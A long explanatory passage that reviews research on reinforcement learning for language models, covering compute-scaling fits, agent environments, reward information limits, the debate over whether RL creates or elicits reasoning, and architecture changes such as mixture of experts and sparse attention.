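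Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the results of reinforcement learning depend on compute. They described the average reward after compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

The reward starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$. At $C_{\text{mid}}$, the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. With $B=1$, each doubling beyond $C_{\text{mid}}$ adds less than the one before, and the model has made two thirds of the gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at four times and 89% at eight times.

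In the longest run, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results from the rest. They tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems from the same mathematics dataset they trained it on, so the finding shows that progress was predictable on problems similar to the training problems.

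The ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The choice of loss function also affected the ceiling, while changes to the order of the training data or the scaling of the advantages mainly affected how fast the model reached it. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. A training run may therefore plateau because the method is weak, even if the base model could improve further.

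Better pretraining also increases the gain from reinforcement learning. In the same study, a larger model reached a higher ceiling, and Cursor found with its later Composer 2 model that lower pretraining loss led to better performance after reinforcement learning.

Some other studies use a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$R(C)=R_0+k\log(C/C_{\text{ref}}).$$

The straight-line formula has no ceiling, and every doubling of compute adds the same amount. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the S-shaped curve on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open base model with 14 billion parameters. The paper fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, where they were often almost indistinguishable, and then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The results stayed closer to the straight line with mathematics problems alone, but levelled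 off when some programming problems were added, and the S-shaped curve then predicted them better. Predictions were accurate for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

A developer can therefore fit early results well and still not know whether it is close to a ceiling. The training budget also limits growth. Reinforcement learning could grow very quickly at first because it used so little compute, but once it takes up much of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. Redwood Research estimated in May 2025 that companies had room to use about 30 times as much reinforcement learning compute as o3 had, and left open whether progress would slow after that.

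### From mathematics to agent tasks

Training an agent requires an environment: a starting situation, a set of tools and a way to check the result. For programming, the starting situation might be a copy of a software project with one feature missing. Many copies of the model try to add the feature, each in its own sandbox, and automatic tests provide the reward. GRPO can compare the attempts by their final rewards even when an attempt involves dozens of commands.

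Early efforts avoided the slow process of running a model's attempts at software engineering tasks. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which used GRPO and a simple rule that compared a model's bug fix with the one developers had actually written. The trained model reached 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Such a rule can give a low score to a correct fix that differs from the developers' version. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because each attempt took so long to evaluate. The limited training probably explains why R1 beat V3 by only seven points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 41 on AIME.

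Developers have since made the environments much more like real work. Cursor trained Composer 2 in realistic coding sessions, with the same tools and scaffold as its product. According to AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, Cursor reused the cloud computers behind its coding agents as training environments. Some attempts finish much earlier than others, so Cursor spreads the work across processes to keep its hardware busy. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, greatly increased its number of environments. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that Cognition's model kept improving with more training steps, but that it overthinks and checks its own work too much in everyday use.

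Building environments has become a business. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI, which supplies training data, says that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. To teach a model to use banking websites, for example, trainers build a simulated site that covers almost every step a customer might take. Scale AI sells such services and describes only its own work, but its account is consistent with what Cursor and Cognition report.

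### How much information a reward carries

A model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets a single reward. Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that this makes reinforcement learning far less efficient than pretraining, and he calculates by how much.

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information, since $\log_2 100{,}000\approx16.6$. A partly trained model can already predict much of the next token, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A reward for success or failure carries at most 1 bit, however long the answer. For a success rate $p$, the amount is

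$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A pass-or-fail result carries 1 bit of information if the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it succeeds one time in a hundred. Ord considers 10,000 tokens per attempt a reasonable estimate for models of o1's generation. At that length, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For agent tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which gives about three million times less than in pretraining.

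Ord hypothesizes from this that reinforcement learning may make a model very good at the tasks it is trained on but bring fewer unexpected gains elsewhere than pretraining does. Pretraining covers nearly everything people write about, so a better base model improves in many areas that its developers never targeted.

Ord himself points out several weaknesses in the argument. The calculation gives an upper limit on the information available, and a model may not learn all of it. Information also varies in value, and knowing whether a solution worked is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Developers can also give partial credit. Reporting how many of 20 tests a solution passed provides up to 4.4 bits, but this would barely narrow a million-fold gap.

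Reinforcement learning can produce large gains in a trained skill despite providing little information per token. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training (10,400 steps with 512 answers each), so its accuracy rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or less than 700 kilobytes. That was enough to raise its AIME score by 62 points, probably because pretraining had already supplied most of what the model needed. Whether reinforcement learning can also create new abilities is a separate question.

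Distillation partly gets around the problem. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, or roughly 4.3 billion in total, and a model can learn something from each token. But a developer still has to pay for the reinforcement learning that finds good solutions. None of this resolves Ord's point about breadth, since Composer 1.5's reported gains were in coding, the area Cursor had trained it in.

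### Tasks that a model can practise many times

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that developers need both an automatic check and a way to let the model attempt the same task many times from the same starting point. He calls the second requirement "grindability". His main example is computer use, in which a model operates websites and applications. It's easy to check whether an order went through, but he says progress has been much slower than in programming and mathematics.

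A developer can run a thousand agents at once, each on its own copy of a software project, but it can't send them all through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Live websites are a particular problem for GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. If the website changes between attempts, the difference in reward may have nothing to do with what the model did.

Patel acknowledges that the slow progress in computer use could have other causes, including a lack of good visual data in pretraining and the large amount of input space that video takes up. The slow progress therefore doesn't prove his point. He also expects faster progress once AI systems can build accurate copies of common applications, which would turn computer use into the kind of task developers can already train on. Scale AI's simulated banking sites are a labour-intensive version of the same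 idea.

His argument is stronger for running a business, winning a court case or managing an election campaign. The result may take months, and nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times with small changes. AI companies hope models won't need training on such tasks. As Patel describes their case, practice on millions of checkable tasks will teach a model general skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, which it can use in new situations without further changes to its parameters. The high cost of training matters less if billions of later conversations benefit from it.

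The evidence on this kind of transfer is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Scale AI's head of product for agents told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations". Because Cheng and colleagues trained on a narrow set of problems, their results don't rule out broader transfer from training in thousands of varied environments.

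## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring them out?

Reinforcement learning could have produced R1-Zero's large gain on AIME by giving the model new abilities or by making it use existing ones more reliably. Researchers have tried to find out which by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at the same problems.

### Base and trained models over many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known version of this test. Its mathematics experiments mainly compared four open base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) to versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning. Another group had trained those versions using GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, with correctness as the only reward. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school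 problems to AIME 2024. Both versions of a model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tested two models with stronger results on AIME, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. These started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also lost their lead as the number of attempts grew.

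The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures. In those fields, most open projects start reinforcement learning from a model that has already had some fine-tuning, so each trained model was compared with the model it started from. One of the programming models, DeepCoder-14B, started from a model distilled from R1.

To see how the curves can cross, suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts. Training raises the rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other, so average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

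GRPO does little to protect rare successes. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, there is a 92% chance that all eight answers in a group will fail, in which case the model learns nothing from that group. Updates from other problems still change the same parameters. In one of Yue's training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

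Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions easier to sample without adding new kinds of reasoning. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The trained model's answers also had low perplexity (the exponential of the average surprise per token) under the base model, as low as the base model's own most typical answers.

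The perplexity test is weaker evidence than it looks. It covered only two AIME problems, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so a decisive step may barely affect it. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%. The solution's perplexity would look ordinary, even though the base model would almost never take that step.

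Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on R1's answers, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts. A smaller model can therefore learn solutions that its base model did not produce in the same number of attempts. This doesn't show whether R1 got those solutions from reinforcement learning or from its own base model, which was far larger.

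Changing the training method barely affected the main result. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, and measured how far each trained model's single-attempt score fell short of the base model's pass@256. The gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. Increasing the number of answers sampled per question during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. They left open whether much longer training would change this.

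### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, pass@k usually checks only the final answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that this overstates the reasoning ability of base models, which often reach the right number through faulty or incomplete reasoning. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged the chains, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. By this measure, DAPO-32B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-32B, stayed ahead of that base model at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024.

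They also explained why a reward for correct answers should improve the reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a correct chain ends in a correct answer, $\beta$ the chance that a faulty chain does, and $p_c$ the share of chains that are correct. The average reward is $\mu=p_c\alpha+(1-p_c)\beta$. For large groups of answers, the expected GRPO advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct chain}}=\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{faulty chain}}=-\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

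where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 20% of chains are correct, correct chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and faulty ones 30% of the time. Then $\mu$ is 0.42 and $\sigma$ about 0.49. A correct chain gets an average push of about +0.97 and a faulty one −0.24. Training therefore favours correct reasoning even though nobody checks it, as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

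Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading some of the chains themselves. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 out of 25 had at least one correct chain. On AIME 2024, five out of six did, excluding one unclear case. The samples are small, but they show that at least some of the base models' rare successes came from correct reasoning. Luck also doesn't explain the programming results well, since guesses rarely produce a working program. But the crossover isn't universal in programming either. Wen and colleagues point to another group's model that kept its advantage up to 1,024 attempts, most clearly on a newer set of programming problems.

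Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model's reasoning more useful. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured how much its answers depended on the chain of thought by cutting the chain off at successive points and calculating how much the probability of the final answer changed. The dependence fell in 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle. In 18, it was close to zero by the end of training, so the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote any reasoning.

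On tasks where the chain ended up unimportant and too vague for another model to work out the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Wen's argument is weak in these cases, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are probably almost equal when the answer hardly depends on the chain. But on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the chain did become more important to the answer. A small amount of fine-tuning on good chains beforehand also fixed much of the problem.

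### Longer and more varied training

Researchers at NVIDIA also objected that most of the early experiments trained on a single field and stopped before the model had explored much. Their ProRL recipe trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for much longer, on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It periodically reset the reference model and used several other measures to keep the answers varied. The researchers reported new reasoning patterns, but also some loss in pass@k.

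*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ProRL models with far more attempts, usually thousands per question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. The team recorded which questions each model solved at least once, because the number solved can stay the same while a model starts solving some questions and stops solving others.

| Trained model | Solved before and after training | Solved only after | Solved only before | Never solved |
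|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Some of these changes are bound to be due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail all 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time. But chance alone should produce similar numbers of gains and losses, and ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost more than three questions for each one it gained. The imbalance was much smaller for the 14-billion-parameter model.

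The effect of training varied widely between puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting and trained models both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, training raised accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% of the questions and the trained model only 30%. The first version of ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model on a few puzzles, including another version of graph colouring, up to the largest number of attempts tested. Newly solved questions made up 0.7% of those the second version solved in mathematics and 3.6% of those it solved elsewhere.

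This supports part of NVIDIA's argument, because the gains were larger on tasks that pretraining had probably covered less well. However, ProRL's starting model had been distilled from R1. The comparison therefore measures what reinforcement learning added to a model that had already learned long chains of thought from a teacher, and that model may have had less room for improvement than a true base model.

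Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the same base model and problems. The reinforcement-trained model scored higher on Minerva with one attempt per problem (40.8% to 36.0%), but the fine-tuned model scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). A loss of coverage is therefore not inevitable when a model specialises in mathematics, and depends partly on how the model is trained.

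### Combining known skills

Small gains in reliability make a large difference over many steps, as in the earlier example of a 20-step job. If a problem has $M$ steps, and success on each one is independent of the others, the chance of solving it is

$$P(q)=\prod_{j=1}^{M}P(s_j).$$

If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 11% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. Such an improvement can look like a new ability in a pass@k test.

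Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four invented algebraic systems. One resembles an Enigma cipher machine with three rotors. Each state is three letters. To combine two states, you add the positions of their matching letters, counting A as zero and starting again after Z, so A, C, Z and B, B, C give B, D, B. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

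Before training, the models failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on the ones they solved. The success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps. The models had never practised a chain of steps during this training, so making single steps more reliable apparently let them finish problems they couldn't solve before.

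Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the number of attempts. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time and so solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. A test with 128 attempts would find no correct answer 73% of the time, while a test with 2,048 would find at least one about 99% of the time. Wu and colleagues often used budgets of that size, so they would usually have counted the same problem as solvable before training. The two papers therefore disagree less about what training does than about how rare a success can be and still count as an existing ability.

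Training also made Llama and Gemma worse at some single operations they had previously done well, though they improved on many they had done poorly. Qwen lost little. A model's reward is averaged over all its training problems, so training can raise it by improving performance on many problems even if performance on a few gets worse.

Wang's experiment deals with carrying out a chain more reliably, but learning to combine skills may be harder. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching each skill separately. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but mostly failed on problems that required combining them. On problems that required a qualitatively new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

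Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, got a more positive result with Countdown, a relative of the Game of 24 in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than it had been trained on, and it produced trees with shapes that had not appeared in training. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. One lopsided shape, with most of the calculations on the right-hand side, remained difficult throughout.

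Part of the difference may come from the model's earlier training. *Select and Improve* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to problems that chained three to five smaller problems together. This training helped a lot if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples. Without any such examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. The two experiments used different tasks, so a small amount of earlier practice may be essential for some tasks but not others.

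Reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills once the model has had some practice at it. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills was not always enough for the combined tasks. An agent that has learned to search a database and to update a calendar may therefore not be able to use the result of one in the other.

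### Random rewards and better sampling

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score even when the reward is meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 experiment cited by Wu and colleagues, Rulin Shao and others rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its score on a set of MATH problems rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to do whatever produced the gain. Shao's group attributed much of the gain to Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code, which became more frequent during training.

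Random rewards can still change a model because GRPO limits how much each update can change a token's probability. The increases and decreases in an answer's probability would otherwise cancel out on average, but the limit affects rare and common tokens differently. This can reinforce whatever the model already tends to write.

The effect mostly did not appear in Llama and OLMo models, and it may not hold even for Qwen on unfamiliar problems. A later study, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), found that Qwen2.5 could complete many of the MATH problems from their opening words, so it had probably seen them during pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains. The original result is therefore good evidence that a higher score doesn't always mean new learning, but weak evidence that rewards in general only bring out old abilities.

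Better sampling from a base model is a more direct argument for elicitation. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du left the model's parameters alone and changed how its answers were sampled. In effect, they raised the probability of each whole answer to a power. With a power of four, an answer that was twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable. For some small models, this came close to GRPO on MATH problems and did better on short programming tasks. However, it took many more tokens per answer, and the base models already had a reasonable chance of success on these tasks.

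### What changes inside the model

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities, researchers should be able to find the parts of a reasoning model inside its base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They first grouped the sentences in each model's chains of thought by the patterns of activity inside the network. This gave 5 to 15 types of reasoning behaviour per model, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal.

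For each type, they searched for a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes that behaviour more likely when added to the base model's internal activity. They then ran the base model and the reasoning model side by side. Whenever the two ranked different next tokens highest, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add, and the base model then generated the token. The researchers measured success as the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that this hybrid closed. For example, if the base model scored 40%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid closed 75% of the gap.

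For models trained with reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average while steering only 5–12% of tokens. For models distilled from R1, they closed 11% of the gap on average, with almost no recovery in the smallest models and 15–20% in the larger ones. This agrees with Yue's finding that distillation adds solutions the base model did not produce. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the models trained with it alone mostly when to use behaviours their base models already had.

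But the hybrid relies on the trained model at every step to decide when to intervene, and the researchers had optimised the vectors to reproduce the trained model's choices. Knowing when to check a result or change approach may also be most of what makes a person good at mathematics. The experiment supports the view that the individual behaviours came from pretraining, but it doesn't show that the base model could have solved the problems by itself.

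*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), an earlier study, found a limit to such steering. It examined backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. A vector computed from the base model's activity reliably made the reasoning model backtrack but did not have this effect on the base model. The base model apparently contained a related signal but used it differently. The reasoning model was distilled, so the result is compatible with Venhoff's much lower figure for distillation.

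Researchers can also study the effects of training in a transformer's attention heads. Each layer has many of these small units, and each head mixes information between positions in its own way. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced which heads contributed to a model's answers before and after training. Fine-tuning and distillation brought many additional heads into use, and most of them stayed in use. GRPO brought in only a few at a time, and these went in and out of use as the reward rose and fell. The heads were already part of the network, and training made them matter for the task.

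Tests of what these heads do gave mixed results. Switching off several of the new heads in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its AIME 2025 score from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the version with 7 billion parameters, switching off the new heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. AIME has only 30 problems, so each change amounts to three or four problems. These changes are too small and inconsistent to show that the new heads produce the better reasoning.

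Reinforcement learning also seems to need only very small changes to a model's parameters. *Thinking Sparks!* cites a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and others that reinforcement learning left most of a model's parameters practically unchanged. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris and others, 2026) reports that training just 13 parameters brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K. Thirteen parameters can't hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the necessary skill. But GSM8K is an easy test for Qwen2.5, and a small adjustment can have large effects when it changes how thousands of later tokens depend on each other.

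*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model after fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. This was possible because the developers had published the model at every stage of its post-training. The task was adding numbers of two to six digits, where the correct intermediate results are always known. Simple classifiers could read the carried digit from the model's internal activity about equally well after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, so the later training had not obviously improved the internal record of the carry.

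The written reasoning did improve. Dalton gave each version of the model chains of thought written by the other versions and asked for a final answer. All three versions did best with chains from the last one. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model better at writing useful intermediate steps, but not much better at using them. On problems where each version finished its answer, only the last version did significantly better with a chain of thought than without one, by 6.2 percentage points.

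Dalton's attempts to change the carry directly were much less successful. In 64 test pairs, replacing the model's internal activity never produced the full answer that a changed carry should have given. Another method did so in at best 12.5% of cases. A classifier may therefore detect information that the model doesn't use in any simple way. The stages of post-training also used different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of its training problems.

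### Scale, and what counts as an ability

Most of these experiments used models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps, and one of the programming models in Yue's study had trained for 832. R1-Zero was far larger and trained for 10,400 steps. Outsiders can't repeat Yue's comparison on the leading closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the base models behind them.

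Reinforcement learning of frontier models should also depend on early successes, unless developers add partial credit or worked solutions. This dependence helps explain why a better base model makes reinforcement learning more productive. Making each step more reliable should help frontier models too, and should help even more on agent tasks with hundreds of steps.

The point at which base models overtake trained ones probably won't carry over to frontier models. Even in small experiments, it depended on the task, the model and the training method, and the loss of coverage was much smaller in Wu's 14-billion-parameter models. Frontier developers also train agents that run programs and read the results, which gives the model information it could not get by writing alone. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that this kind of interaction might lead to new reasoning, but none of these experiments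 show whether it does.

They also leave open whether a success that was possible but extremely rare before reinforcement learning counts as an existing ability. If any probability above zero counted, a base model would already have the ability to produce any proof, and reinforcement learning could never create a new ability. A useful definition therefore has to set a minimum success rate or a maximum number of attempts.

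A success rate of one in a million is too low for almost any practical purpose. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, a million attempts would use 10 billion tokens, and there would still be a 37% chance that none of them succeeded. A very valuable result might justify the cost if a computer can check the proofs or programs, but nobody would normally say that such a model can solve the problem.

Two models with the same tiny success rate can differ greatly in how much reinforcement learning could help them. One might be guessing a six-digit code, while the other might be attempting a ten-step problem and getting each step right 25% of the time, which also gives a success rate of about one in a million. Reinforcement learning directly on either problem would almost never produce a success, since only about one in 60,000 groups of 16 answers would contain one. But the second model would solve two-step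 problems of the same kind about 6% of the time, and training could start there. If it eventually reached 98% on every step, it would solve the ten-step problem about 82% of the time.

It seems reasonable to say that this second model gained an ability, even though all the steps came from pretraining. For a developer who wants to know what the finished model can do, the ten-step problem counts as new. Both stages contributed to the improvement, because the model needed the steps from pretraining to start the problem and reinforcement learning to finish it.

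## Changes in architecture, pretraining methods and data

Post-training builds on what the base model has already learned, so better base models could explain much of the progress since GPT-4. A developer can improve a base model by changing the network, the training method or the text it trains on.

Outsiders can study these changes mainly in open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters and often a technical report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their frontier models. Unconfirmed reports from 2023 described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts. That design is also the most visible difference between recent open models and a textbook transformer.

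### What changed inside the transformer

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish some of the strongest open models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that is still a transformer, in which every layer has attention and a smaller network that processes each token separately. The biggest changes are that the model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token and compresses what it stores about earlier text. Figures from *Kimi K2* (2025), *Kimi K3* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) show how small that share has become.

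| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |

Both companies also changed the optimiser, which uses the calculated direction of improvement to update the parameters. AdamW, long the standard, sets each parameter's step size separately. The newer Muon treats a layer's parameters as a grid and evens out the whole update. If the raw update would move the layer ten times as far in one direction as in another, Muon makes the two moves about equal. DeepSeek credits Muon with faster and more stable training. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with a modified version of Muon and reports no sudden jumps in the loss.

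### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same small network in each layer. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many alternatives, called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts, and the model runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. It then adds up their outputs:

$$y=E_{\text{shared}}(h)+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top-}k} g_i(h)\,E_i(h).$$

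Here $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the token, $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(h)$ is its weight. Suppose four experts get scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and $k=2$. The model runs only the first two. If it rescales their scores to add up to 1, their weights are 0.625 and 0.375. Many designs also have a shared expert that processes every token.

Training can go wrong if the router keeps choosing the same experts. Those experts then get most of the training and improve, which makes the router choose them even more. DeepSeek therefore adds a correction to each expert's score. After every training step, it adjusts the corrections so that overused experts become less likely to be chosen and underused ones more likely. The corrections affect only which experts run, and the original scores still determine how much weight each chosen expert's output gets.

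Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 main experts for each token. An ordinary network with the same total number of parameters would need about 27 times as much computation per token. The benefit for training is much smaller, because a mixture of experts usually performs worse than an ordinary network of the same total size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the training benefit at about twofold, based on earlier studies. The hardware also has to store all the parameters, including those the model doesn't use for a given token.

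The mixture-of-experts design is older than GPT-4. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists GShard, a 2020 transformer with over 600 billion parameters that used two experts per token. Current models split the network into many more, smaller experts. According to the same survey, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 all share this basic design and differ mainly in details.

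### Compressed and sparse attention

In standard attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. The model also stores numbers for every earlier token in every layer to avoid recalculating them. For very long inputs, this store, called the KV cache, can exceed a chip's memory.

DeepSeek-V4 reduces both costs with compressed sparse attention. It first merges the stored numbers for every $m$ tokens into a single entry, using a weighted average whose weights it has learned. A small component called the indexer then estimates how relevant each entry $s$ is to the current token $t$:

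$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{h} w_{t,h}\,\max\big(0,\;q_{t,h}\cdot k_s\big).$$

The list $k_s$ is a short description of the entry. The lists $q_{t,h}$ describe several kinds of information in earlier text that might be relevant to the current token, and $w_{t,h}$ sets how much each one counts. The model runs full attention only on the entries with the highest scores. It also attends to the most recent tokens in uncompressed form, because nearby words usually matter most.

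For example, in a text of one million tokens, with $m=4$ and 1,000 entries kept, the indexer scores 250,000 entries using low-precision arithmetic, which takes less compute. Full attention is then applied to only the 1,000 kept entries and the recent tokens. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4 instead merge much longer stretches of text into each entry and apply full attention to all the entries.

With one million tokens of input, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs, even though it uses more parameters per token. V3.2 already had sparse attention, so the saving over a standard transformer is larger. DeepSeek estimates that the cache is about 2% of the size it would be with one common older configuration.

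DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes further by letting several layers share the same stored entries and by storing each number in four bits. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model, so a million tokens would take about 0.9 gigabytes instead of 389. Each new token requires only a quarter more computation when the text is a million tokens long than when it is 4,000. The model also uses only half as many parameters to read a token as to write one, which suits agents because they often read long files and tool outputs.

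These savings make long tasks much cheaper, but they don't show that long reasoning needed a new kind of attention. GPT-4 launched with input limits of about 8,000 and 33,000 tokens, too few for the 56,000 tokens that o3 used per sample on ARC-AGI-1. But OpenAI raised the limit to 128,000 in November 2023, almost a year before o1-preview came out. So efficient attention probably matters more for the cost of today's agents than for the first gains in reasoning.

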